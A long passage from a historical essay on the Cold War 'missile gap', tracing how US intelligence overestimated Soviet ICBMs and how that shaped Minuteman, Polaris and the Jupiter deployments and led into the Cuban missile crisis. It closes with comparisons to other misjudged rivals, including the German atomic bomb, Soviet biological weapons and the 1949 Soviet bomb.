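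Strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tried to allow for error in the forecasts. They had read that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s, so they tested their conclusions against an attack with only 150 or 250, which seemed a generous allowance. But the CIA had stopped sending its estimates to contractors after 1958, the year the forecasts peaked. RAND then got its figures from the Air Force, and almost nobody at RAND knew that other agencies were predicting as few as 50 missiles. Even the lowest number RAND tested was higher than the actual Soviet force.

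Senator Symington took up the missile gap, as he had the bomber gap. In the summer of 1958 he brought Thomas Lanphier to see Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA. Lanphier had once been Symington's assistant and now worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM and stood to gain from a large Soviet program. He insisted there had been many more than six Soviet ICBM tests. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so six were too few for the forecast of 100 missiles within a year or two. Lanphier was right that the figures conflicted, but he concluded that the CIA had miscounted the tests, when in fact the forecast was wrong. An investigation found no extra tests and suggested that his sources had mixed in shorter-range missiles.

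John F. Kennedy, then a senator from Massachusetts, used the missile gap in his 1958 reelection campaign and again when he ran for president. He blamed the supposed Soviet lead on "complacent miscalculations" and "penny-pinching budget cutbacks". He also argued, more carefully, that the evidence was uncertain and that if the country had to err, it should "err on the side of security". The estimators had used the same insurance reasoning. Journalists also pressed the issue, especially the columnist Joseph Alsop.

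When the agencies lowered their figures, their critics treated the correction as a trick. In 1959 the defense secretary had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said that there was no gap, because intelligence analysts now considered what the Soviet Union intended to do and not only what it could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson called Dulles to a closed hearing to find out why "the yardstick" had changed. Dulles repeatedly answered that more evidence had come in, mostly from the additional tests. Parkinson and Potter call it the roughest hearing of the affair and report that the senators' scepticism influenced the next several estimates.

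### What Kennedy heard and what Eisenhower withheld

Dulles briefed Kennedy for more than two hours on 23 July 1960, during the campaign, and covered Soviet missiles and bombers. Day's *Of myths and missiles* thus refutes the popular story that Kennedy attacked Eisenhower over the missile gap because nobody had shown him the intelligence. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles replied that this was a question for the Defense Department. His answer fits the custom, described earlier, that intelligence officers did not assess American forces.

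Kennedy may still have left the briefing expecting a missile gap. Day writes that CIA analysts argued for no more than a dozen Soviet ICBMs, but that was their estimate of how many were already deployed. In the estimate that appeared nine days after the briefing, they forecast 150 for mid-1961. The United States had at one point scheduled 65 Atlas missiles for 1961. If Dulles reported the CIA's view accurately, Kennedy could have concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have more than twice as many ICBMs as the United States. The Army and Navy's figure of 50 would have given him less reason to think so.

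Eisenhower was more sceptical. He had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, why the bomber gap had never appeared, and Goodpaster found that the forecasts had assumed a second bomber factory that the Soviets never built. But Eisenhower could not show the public why he doubted the missile gap, because his evidence came from the U-2 and a radar in Turkey, both still secret. When Symington handed him a letter in August 1958 saying that the CIA was misleading him, Eisenhower replied only that Symington's sources could not know everything.

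Publishing the photographs might not have settled the matter anyway. They showed places without missiles, but critics could point to places the U-2 had not reached, including Plesetsk, a suspected site in the north. Eisenhower had also halted the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly in the hope of an arms agreement. The flight of 1 May 1960 was supposed to photograph Plesetsk, but the Soviet Union shot it down, which exposed the program and ended the flights before the question was settled.

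### Corona and Penkovsky

In February 1958, Eisenhower had approved a replacement for the U-2: Corona, a satellite that photographed the Soviet Union from orbit and sent the film back to earth in a capsule. It failed for more than a year. In August 1960, the fourteenth attempt returned more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp but covered far more ground, which the agencies needed to rule out undiscovered missile sites across a very large country.

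Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960 and met their officers the next April. In a report dated 16 May 1961, he described the missile gap as a hoax. He said Khrushchev's ICBM program was practically nonexistent, although the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles because its whole economy could serve the effort. The agencies did not rely on him at first. A footnote to the June 1961 estimate, almost certainly based on his reports, mentions senior Soviet officers who called the talk of hundreds of missiles "idle", but the estimate's main figure stayed at 50 to 100.

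The agencies corrected the estimate over that summer. In a memorandum that the State Department later published, intelligence officials wrote that 50 to 100 was probably too high, and that they had wrongly assumed a steady deployment of the first missile. Interpreters identified two ICBM complexes under construction in Corona photographs from June and July. The complexes closely resembled installations at the test range, so interpreters now knew what to look for. Many other suspected areas turned out to be empty. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the published text of the estimate of 21 September, reports good coverage of more than half of the most likely deployment areas. With that much coverage, the failure to find more missiles was strong evidence that there were few. The agencies cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers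 and attributed the small force to the decision of about 1958.

Four days later Alsop printed the gist of the secret estimate in *The Washington Post*. He wrote that the estimated maximum number of Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200 to well under 50, too few for a surprise attack on the United States.

The Air Force still dissented, estimating that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 by mid-1963. The other agencies expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963, and a later count put the number at 91.

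## What the missile gap changed in American weapons programs and their safety

In late September 1961, within days of the estimate that lowered the count of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recommended building about 1,000 of the new Minuteman ICBMs. He already knew that the Soviet Union was behind, so the usual explanation, that Americans built missiles to close a gap they believed in, can't explain his recommendation.

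The overestimate could have influenced only what came after it, so the dates of the main decisions help to show what it could have caused.

| Date | American decision | What officials believed about Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| May 1954 | Air Force gives its first ICBM, Atlas, top priority | in development |
| September 1955 | Eisenhower gives the ICBM the highest national priority | in development |
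| November 1955 | Pentagon approves two shorter-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter | in development |
| 1 October 1957 | Strategic Air Command begins keeping bombers on 15-minute alert | one tested that August |
| November–December 1957 | Pentagon orders production of both Thor and Jupiter; NATO accepts missiles in Europe in principle | up to 500 possible by mid-1961 |
| Winter 1957–58 | Pentagon speeds up Polaris, a submarine missile, and approves work on Minuteman | up to 500 possible by mid-1961 |
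| January 1961 | Eisenhower sets final goals of 540 Minuteman missiles and 19 Polaris submarines | about 150 launchers by mid-1961 (CIA) |
| February 1961 | McNamara proposes faster Polaris construction and room to double Minuteman production | forecast unchanged, but McNamara doubts the gap |
| September 1961 | McNamara recommends about 1,000 Minuteman missiles by mid-1967 | 10–25 launchers |
| June 1962 | Kennedy orders coded locks for nuclear weapons in NATO | far fewer than the United States has |

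### Before and after Sputnik

The United States made the ICBM a priority two years before Sputnik and the estimate of 500. In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann recommended a much faster program, largely because hydrogen bombs were becoming light enough for a missile to carry. The committee also worried, correctly, that the Soviet Union was working on the same weapon, and the Soviet Union flew one first. This concern helped start the American program, but it did not depend on any count of deployed missiles.

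Some recent claims about the missile gap are too strong. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the gap set off an American "sprint" that hastened the arrival of ICBMs, and that better intelligence could have delayed them. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the sprint may have brought them forward by about five years. But that essay's timeline includes a failed American ICBM test on 11 June 1957, four months before Sputnik. The overestimate did not start the ICBM program, though it could have affected how many missiles the United States built after 1957 and how fast.

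The missile gap more plausibly influenced the decisions of the following winter. The Pentagon had expected to choose between Thor and Jupiter, which did the same job, but after Sputnik it put both into production. It also moved the date for the first Polaris submarines up to 1960. Gene Poteat, an engineer who worked on missile guidance in those years, told the JFK Library forum that people in his industry thought they were in "a deadly race" and that the Soviet Union had outgunned them.

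It is hard to say how much of this came from the estimate and how much from Sputnik itself. The launch made it plain to everyone that a Soviet rocket could carry a warhead a long way. Eisenhower would have faced demands for more missiles even if the agencies had predicted a Soviet force of only four. The bomber alert had even less to do with the estimate. It began three days before Sputnik, although the alarm after the launch gave Strategic Air Command a reason to expand the alert and spread its aircraft over more bases.

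### Kennedy's first increases

On 6 February 1961, McNamara told reporters that there was probably no missile gap. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, later told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that by February or March they had concluded the idea was "a hundred and 80 degrees off" and the United States was ahead. McNamara's statement embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had warned of a gap in the campaign he had just won.

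Two weeks later McNamara still asked for about $2 billion more for the 1962 military budget, a little over half of it for strategic forces and air defense. He wanted five Polaris submarines ten months early and enough factory capacity to double Minuteman production if needed later. He based these requests on the vulnerability of American forces in his review, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. Deterrence depended on the ability to strike back after an attack, he wrote, and not on comparing missile numbers "except in a most indirect way". American bombers sat on about 60 bases, and two-thirds of them had no protection without warning well in advance.

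The indirect way was important, though, because four launchers could not have destroyed 60 bases, but the official forecast in February 1961 was still much higher. McNamara may have doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead but still believed that it could soon launch a disarming attack. If so, the overestimate made his requests seem more urgent, even though he did not use a gap to justify them.

Speeding up Polaris probably made a mistaken war less likely, which complicates the idea that a faster program is a more dangerous one. McNamara wanted to get rid of weapons that could survive only if a president decided quickly on ambiguous evidence. Polaris submarines were very hard to find at sea, so a president with several of them could wait to learn whether a warning was false.

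Other parts of the review suggest that the United States had bought weapons faster than it had tested them or built the means to control them, though the review does not attribute this to the missile gap. McNamara found that the reliability of American missiles under operational conditions was uncertain, that nobody had systematically tried to determine it, and that more test firings were needed. He also reported that destroying about a dozen sites would leave American forces without any high-level command. He thought this weakness made the forces more prone to accidents and less likely to respond when they should.

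### Why about 1,000 Minuteman missiles?

The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* (1961) proposed 900 Minuteman missiles in protected underground silos and 100 on trains by mid-1967. The Air Force wanted 2,600. McNamara put the current Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers, somewhat above the new estimate, and wrote that its growth appeared "deliberately paced, not a crash program".

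According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, Eisenhower's goal of 540 missiles was for mid-1964. McNamara planned 600 for that date, only 60 more. Most of the other 400 came from planning three years further ahead, so the increase over Eisenhower's plan was smaller than it looks. The increase in Polaris was much larger, from Eisenhower's 19 authorized submarines to 41.

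The administration also did not settle permanently on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By late 1963 it planned to have 1,200 in 1969, down from an earlier goal of 1,300. In November 1965 McNamara's *Recommended FY67-71 SRF*, a memorandum on strategic forces, kept the number at 1,000.

McNamara may have settled on 1,000 missiles because he was bargaining with the Air Force. Fred Kaplan said at the JFK Library forum that the White House had wanted 600, the Joint Chiefs 2,000 and Strategic Air Command 10,000. According to Kaplan, McNamara told Kennedy he had chosen 1,000 because he could not get the Chiefs any lower. Gilpatric told a similar story in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting. He remembered that the Air Force first asked for several thousand missiles and then for 2,000, and that he and McNamara recommended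 1,000 after months of argument.

Gilpatric thought the Air Force was partly worried about the Navy, which was getting ahead of it with Polaris. When Labor Secretary Arthur Goldberg visited missile bases to settle some strikes, Air Force officers persuaded him to tell Kennedy directly that McNamara was wrong. Kennedy ignored the advice. Most of the pressure seems to have come from the Air Force. McNamara's memorandum shows that the Army and Navy chiefs had at first recommended no more than 100 additional Minuteman missiles in the 1963 budget, the same number McNamara proposed, while the Air Force asked for 600.

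If bargaining explains the number, better intelligence about the Soviet Union would have done little to reduce it, because the people bargaining already had that intelligence. The intelligence did give McNamara a stronger case against 2,600. John Prados argued at the forum that discovering there was no gap led the United States to cut back Minuteman, which is true if the cut is measured against what the Air Force wanted.

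McNamara himself gave strategic reasons. He wanted to be able to answer a Soviet attack by striking the remaining Soviet bombers and missiles, while holding back enough weapons to threaten Soviet cities. This strategy, called counterforce, requires more missiles as the other side builds more. His target list for 1967 allowed for 450 to 1,300 Soviet ICBM sites, between a third and more than half of all the targets. He listed most of these ICBM sites as hardened, although he wrote that there was no evidence yet that the Soviet Union was hardening its missiles.

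The correction of September 1961 had therefore removed the overestimate of the current Soviet missile force, but the size of the future force was still uncertain. As McNamara pointed out, it depended on decisions that Moscow might not yet have made, and satellites could not detect those. But he was also confident that the United States would notice a Soviet build-up in time to respond, since he was expanding Minuteman production capacity to more than 60 missiles a month. That was a good reason to order fewer missiles and wait.

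In November 1961 Kennedy received *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*. The State Department's catalogue attributes it to his military adviser, Maxwell Taylor, though the text refers to Taylor in the third person. Most of Kennedy's staff thought the planned forces exceeded what purely military reasons could justify, "particularly when the more recent intelligence estimates are taken into account". They also asked whether a larger American force might push the Soviet Union into a build-up it would not otherwise have undertaken, an example of the security dilemma. But Kennedy approved roughly what McNamara had proposed.

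Because planners were uncertain, caution favored the larger force. In *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 2*, Major William Smith advised Taylor that force planning "is not a science" and that any error had to be on the conservative side. As a candidate, Kennedy had made the same argument.

The later history of the program makes strategy a less convincing explanation. By 1963 McNamara had moved away from counterforce towards "assured destruction", the ability to destroy much of the Soviet population and industry after absorbing an attack. This required far fewer missiles, but the number the administration wanted had not changed much. Kermit Gordon, the budget director, used McNamara's own figures to show the excess in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963). Under expected conditions, American forces could meet the goal in 1969 without any Minuteman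 missiles. With 950 they could very nearly meet it even under pessimistic assumptions, and another 250 would raise the expected Soviet deaths from 158 million to 164 million.

Gordon proposed only to delay some of the missiles, partly because slower production would leave more time for testing and produce a more reliable weapon with fewer expensive modifications. He expected objections that the Joint Chiefs had already agreed to the plan and that Congress might not accept a budget without a further build-up. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22* reported that Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, also seemed to think that 950 missiles could do almost the same job as 1,200, but had not pressed for a cut.

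Public opinion was another obstacle, and the missile gap had a more lasting effect on it. After Kennedy's campaign, building less than Eisenhower had planned would have been awkward. The November 1961 memorandum warned of a "fairly widespread national attitude" that security required ever more missiles and airpower. Years of speeches about the gap had presumably encouraged that attitude, which a secret estimate could not change.

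None of these reasons seems to have fully convinced Kennedy. At a budget meeting on 5 December 1962, which he secretly recorded, he told his advisers, "I don't see quite why we're building as many as we're building," according to excerpts in the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget* (1962). AccessWDUN's *Tapes* (2002), a news report on the same recording, instead emphasizes his worry that the United States might fall behind. He could have held both views. Early in 1963 he repeatedly asked for a history of the missile gap, and Tim Naftali suspects that he wanted it to help him argue for a smaller Minuteman force.

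Better intelligence would probably have helped most if it had come earlier. By November 1961 the United States had 600 Minuteman missiles on order. An accurate estimate in 1958 or 1959 might have kept that number down and denied Kennedy a campaign issue. By the time the agencies corrected their estimates, the program had contracts and supporters in Congress, and the public expected it to grow.

### Jupiter missiles and nuclear weapons in allied hands

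The clearest case of a hurried deployment was in Europe. Thor and Jupiter could fly only about 1,500 miles, so they had to be close to the Soviet Union. In March 1957, before Sputnik, Britain had agreed in principle to take Thors. But the United States made its general offer of missiles to NATO that December, when it wanted to reassure its allies and have something in place before its ICBMs were ready. Italy accepted 30 Jupiters and Turkey 15. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of research on the crisis, concludes that the myth of the missile gap contributed to the deployment of American missiles in Europe.

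The Jupiters stood above ground and took about 15 minutes to prepare for launch, so they would probably be destroyed in a war unless they were fired first. McNamara's February 1961 review warned that American nuclear forces overseas depended "even more on fast and therefore risky decisions" than those at home. Between October 1961 and August 1962, lightning struck Jupiters in Italy four times. Two of the strikes partly armed warheads, each about 90 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Air Force put up towers to divert lightning only after the fourth strike.

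Allied crews would operate many of these weapons, but American law required Americans to keep custody of the warheads. Late in 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases to see how well this worked. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them. At a base in West Germany he saw fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs and ready for German pilots to fly. The only guard was an American soldier with a rifle, who could hardly have stopped the pilots from taking off.

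In February 1961, the committee advised Kennedy not to send the Jupiters to Turkey and suggested using a Polaris submarine with an American crew instead. Agnew and engineers at another weapons laboratory, Sandia, promoted a coded lock that would keep a bomb from working until someone entered the right numbers. On 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, Kennedy ordered such locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those that American troops would use.

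The Jupiters were deployed largely because of haste over the missile gap. Without the alarm of late 1957, the Pentagon might well have chosen Thor alone, and it would have had less reason to hurry unprotected missiles into Italy and Turkey. A slower deployment might also have given engineers time to deal with the danger from lightning.

NATO commanders kept the fighter-bombers loaded because Soviet medium-range missiles, which American intelligence had counted fairly accurately, could destroy their bases with little warning. NATO had planned since 1954 to use nuclear weapons early against a Soviet invasion because it expected to have fewer troops, not because of Soviet ICBMs. The weak custody that alarmed Agnew therefore came mostly from trying to be ready for a real threat, and a better estimate of Soviet ICBMs would not have fixed it.

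Haste only partly explains the missing locks. Fred Iklé of RAND had recommended combination locks in 1958, but no suitable device was ready when NATO accepted the weapons. A government that felt less hurried could still have waited for the locks before handing so many weapons to allied forces.

Correcting the estimate did not stop the deployment of the Jupiters either. An outline of the Cuban missile crisis on the site JFK: The Last Speech dates the plans for the 15 missiles to 1959, but those in Turkey became operational only in 1962, after the gap had disappeared from the estimates. Kennedy's officials had considered canceling them in the spring of 1961 but decided in June that canceling would look weak, because Khrushchev had just taken a hard line with Kennedy at their meeting in Vienna.

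### The Gilpatric speech

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric told a meeting of businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union. According to the excerpts in TIME's *Our Real Strength*, he listed 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles of all kinds. He said that even after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first.

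Kennedy read the speech in advance, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote parts of it. In a recorded interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric said the speech was meant to show Moscow that the United States would resist any threat to Berlin, and to persuade NATO allies to build up their non-nuclear forces. He went to Europe straight after the speech and found that it made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defense ministers easier.

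Gilpatric's speech came at a bad time for Khrushchev. A Soviet Party Congress was under way, and four days earlier Khrushchev had withdrawn his deadline for a settlement over Berlin. *Are you really in a race?* cites Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the speech at RAND, for the view that Moscow took it as a deliberate humiliation in reply to a concession. The essay also describes the test of the largest nuclear bomb in history, on 30 October, as part of the immediate Soviet response. This is wrong, or at least incomplete, because Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke.

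The speech showed Khrushchev that the Americans knew how few missiles he had and were willing to say so officially. It was probably more a confirmation than a surprise, because Joseph Alsop's newspaper column had revealed much of this a month earlier. At the JFK Library forum, Naftali argued that the speech still had a large effect. He said Khrushchev's whole security policy had relied on the bluff, and that without it Khrushchev decided to frighten the United States by putting pressure on it around the world. According to Soviet records, Khrushchev told his colleagues in early 1962 that the Americans would now play the position-of-strength game he had been playing.

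### Missiles for Cuba

Naftali believes this course led to the Cuban missile crisis. The other main explanation is that Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba. The United States had backed a failed invasion by Cuban exiles in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro. Khrushchev presented the plan to his Defense Council on 21 May 1962 as a way to prevent an American invasion, according to HistoryNet.

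Historians still disagree about how to weigh Khrushchev's two motives for putting missiles in Cuba, offsetting Soviet strategic inferiority and protecting the island. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes the missiles as a "quick solution" to that inferiority. Air & Space Forces Magazine also treats it as Khrushchev's most serious problem, but adds that he worried about losing Castro to Chinese influence. The Cold War International History Project has published the account Khrushchev gave the Czechoslovak leader on 30 October 1962, two days after he agreed to withdraw the missiles. That account needs some care as evidence, because he already had an American promise not to invade Cuba, and protecting the island was the one aim he could say he had achieved.

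The choice of weapons suggests that the nuclear balance mattered a great deal. The Soviet Union had few ICBMs but hundreds of medium-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba but not from Soviet territory. Troops and aircraft alone might have deterred an invasion of Cuba, but they would have done little to make up for the shortage of ICBMs. The missiles served both purposes, and Khrushchev may not have felt a need to rank them.

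The speech seems to have been a contributing cause at most. American superiority and the threat to Cuba would have troubled Khrushchev even if Gilpatric had stayed silent. The Kennedy administration might have done better to tell Khrushchev privately that it knew he was bluffing. Naftali pointed out that Kennedy and his brother Robert had a secret channel to Khrushchev, and that nobody in the administration seems to have suggested using it to do so. Naftali did not think the public speech was reckless, and he was unsure whether a private message would have changed Khrushchev's behavior. A private message also would not have persuaded the allies.

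During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force hurried to get the first Minuteman missiles ready in Montana. Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert (1962) wrote to Kennedy on 26 October that the Air Force was making urgent efforts "without sacrificing the established safety standards", but the political scientist Scott Sagan later found that officers there had improvised a way around some of the safeguards against an unauthorized launch. The crisis caused that haste, and the overestimate of the 1950s contributed only insofar as it had helped cause the crisis.

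The Jupiters also played a part in the crisis. On one of the tapes, Kennedy compares the missiles in Cuba to the United States putting missiles in Turkey, which he thinks would be "damn dangerous". An adviser reminds him that the United States has done so. Kennedy later secretly promised to remove the Jupiters from Turkey as part of the settlement. They were gone by April 1963, about a year after they had become operational, and a Polaris submarine in the Mediterranean replaced them, as the congressional committee had recommended two years before.

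## Other rivals misjudged, in both directions

The bomber gap and the missile gap were mistakes by the same agencies about the same rival, a few years apart, so they can't show that governments usually overestimate their rivals. Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, added an older case in *Are you really in a race?*, which he wrote in 2022 for people working on AI. He argues that some of the best scientists of two generations joined a race against a totalitarian rival that was not racing, first to build an atomic bomb before Germany and then to match Soviet missiles. He thinks the main effect both times was to bring a dangerous weapon into the world sooner. Belfield spends only a few lines on governments that underestimated a rival, so he may have picked the cases that fit.

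### The German atomic bomb

German scientists were the first to split the uranium atom, in 1938. Physicists abroad, many of them Jewish refugees from Hitler, feared that Germany would also be the first to build an atomic bomb. One refugee, Leo Szilárd, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible. The letter asked for fairly little, mainly regular contact between the government and the physicists, a supply of uranium and money for experiments. Roosevelt approved an atomic program in October 1941. It became the Manhattan Project, which used 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year.

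Germany considered a similar effort and decided against it in June 1942. The physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, also could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, according to Belfield.

The fear of a German crash program therefore became unfounded only in June 1942. When Einstein signed the letter, Germany had not yet decided whether to build a bomb, and physicists who thought it might were right. The mistake was to keep believing in the program for two years after Germany had rejected it.

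Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, because the United States would have been unlikely to spend so much in peacetime and the Soviet Union relied heavily on stolen American designs. He suggests that governments might have had a better chance of agreeing on international control if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. He presents this as speculation. The estimate of a decade is probably the weakest part, because physicists in several countries understood the principle by 1939, and the Cold War could have given governments a motive to build the bomb after the war with Germany.

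If haste reduced safety here, it was mainly by leaving less time to decide how to control the weapon. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilárd on the bomb's use against Japan, warning that cities everywhere would be in danger of "sudden annihilation" if rival powers had such weapons without controls.

A better estimate became available late in the war. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an American team that followed the Allied armies to investigate German atomic research, found papers in Strasbourg showing that this research was still at an early stage. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had heard from a British colleague that autumn that there was no German program to deter. He was the only scientist to resign from the project for that reason. Daniel Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, writes that a threat of deportation kept Rotblat from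 telling his colleagues why he left.

Rotblat later recalled another reason for his decision. The bomb was taking the Americans so long that he thought the Germans were unlikely to finish first. Anyone at Los Alamos could have concluded the same without secret intelligence. A reader who commented on Belfield's essay saw a second danger, that people who have invested years in a project rarely abandon it when the reason for it disappears. Belfield agreed that stopping is probably harder than not starting.

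### Soviet biological weapons

Belfield lists the Soviet biological weapons program as another race based on a mistake, this time by Moscow. The United States announced the end of its own program on 25 November 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. In April 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons program in history, partly, Belfield writes, because it assumed the Americans would cheat.

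According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Soviet leadership had approved the expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed. The program eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, including seven or eight plants that together could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

American officials had given Moscow a reason to be suspicious. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After November 1969 they also had a double agent claim that the United States was secretly continuing its biological program. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by midyear.

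It is less clear that the deception had much effect. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history and thought it might have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They also suggest in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) that the Soviet Union made more of an anthrax weapon because it thought the United States was doing so. But after interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. The deception does not appear in the Central Committee papers that researchers obtained, although those papers date from 1986 to 1992 and could easily omit something that mattered in 1971.

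The false belief seems to have helped sustain the program rather than cause it. The Soviet Union started work on biological weapons in 1928, when no other country had a program. By the 1970s, senior scientists, military officers and the arms industry all had a stake in it. Soviet intelligence never found an American program between 1971 and 1992, but the Soviet work continued.

Fear of the United States also does not explain the weapons very well. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the program, writes in *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax for use against the United States and its allies. Leitenberg found that the delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, except for Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. The program did endanger people living near it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk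 and killed more than 60 people, though it is hard to know whether a smaller program would have avoided the accident.

The Soviet Union sped up its biological weapons program after the United States had stopped its own, and the treaty banning such weapons provided no inspections. Britain and the United States formally asked Moscow to end the program only in March 1990, after the director of one of its main laboratories had defected. Anyone who cites this case to argue for restraint has to accept that the restraint was not mutual. The United States may still have been right to stop, since it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

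### The surprise of 1949

American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate as analysts revised them. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

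The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, argued that the error was only a "few months", according to the National Security Archive. That is roughly true counting from mid-1950, but *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, calls this the earliest date at which a bomb was "remotely possible". The error was almost four years when measured from the estimate's most probable date.

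The analysts relied too heavily on what they knew about uranium. The United States had nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with as little as 1 or 2 percent. The United States and Britain had also bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. The analysts concluded that a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviet program back, whatever help it got from spies and captured German scientists.

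They had good evidence that this was wrong. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was making very pure calcium, which is useful for extracting uranium metal. By January 1947 the factory was shipping 30 tons a month. The United States produced three to five tons a year, and nobody knew of a non-nuclear use for so much calcium of that purity. According to Steury, each month's shipments would have been enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal.

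In June 1947 the analysts calculated that the calcium implied two large plutonium reactors. But they thought the Soviet Union had too little ore to supply them, so they decided that the program must be going badly. They in effect trusted prewar geological surveys over direct evidence of a large program from a source inside the factory, and so gave too much weight to the missing ore. Analysts made the opposite mistake during the missile gap, when they gave too little weight to the missing missile bases.

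The June 1947 report also included a worst case, which assumed that the Soviet Union would advance as quickly as the United States had. On that assumption, it could have a bomb in January 1950 at the earliest, about four months after it actually got one. Worst-case reasoning, which did so much damage in the missile gap, would have been more accurate here than the official best guess.

American estimates were still inaccurate after the shock of 1949. In August 1950 a CIA memorandum credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs, but Garthoff writes that it had no stockpile of ready weapons that year. The 1949 Soviet test also helped the advocates of a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. President Truman approved work on the bomb in January 1950, over the objections of Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists. Underestimating a rival can therefore also lead to haste, when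 the truth comes out suddenly. The Soviet Union really was racing to build a hydrogen bomb, and it tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test. The timing again surprised the United States, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

### The missile build-up of the 1960s

After the missile gap, American intelligence began to underestimate Soviet ICBMs. The Soviet force leveled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965 and then grew very fast. The table compares forecasts with later counts, all from Garthoff.

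| Date of forecast | Forecast for | ICBM launchers expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

In 1964 even the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have only 600 to 900 launchers by mid-1970. The Soviets exceeded the forecasts, and might have exceeded them by more if an arms agreement in 1972 had not stopped further growth.

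By 1965 the agencies no longer assumed that Moscow wanted a large force as fast as possible. They thought it would settle for "a satisfactory deterrent", and this assumption distorted their forecasts for years.

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND during the missile gap, used this record to attack the idea that Americans always exaggerated the Soviet threat. He collected the long-range forecasts of Soviet ICBMs, submarine missiles and bombers that defense secretaries had given Congress from 1962 onwards, and compared them with what the Soviet Union built. He published the comparison in *Foreign Policy* in 1974 and gave detailed figures in a 1976 article, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009). In 51 forecasts, the low end of the range never exceeded the actual number, the midpoint exceeded it only twice, and the high end reached it only nine times.

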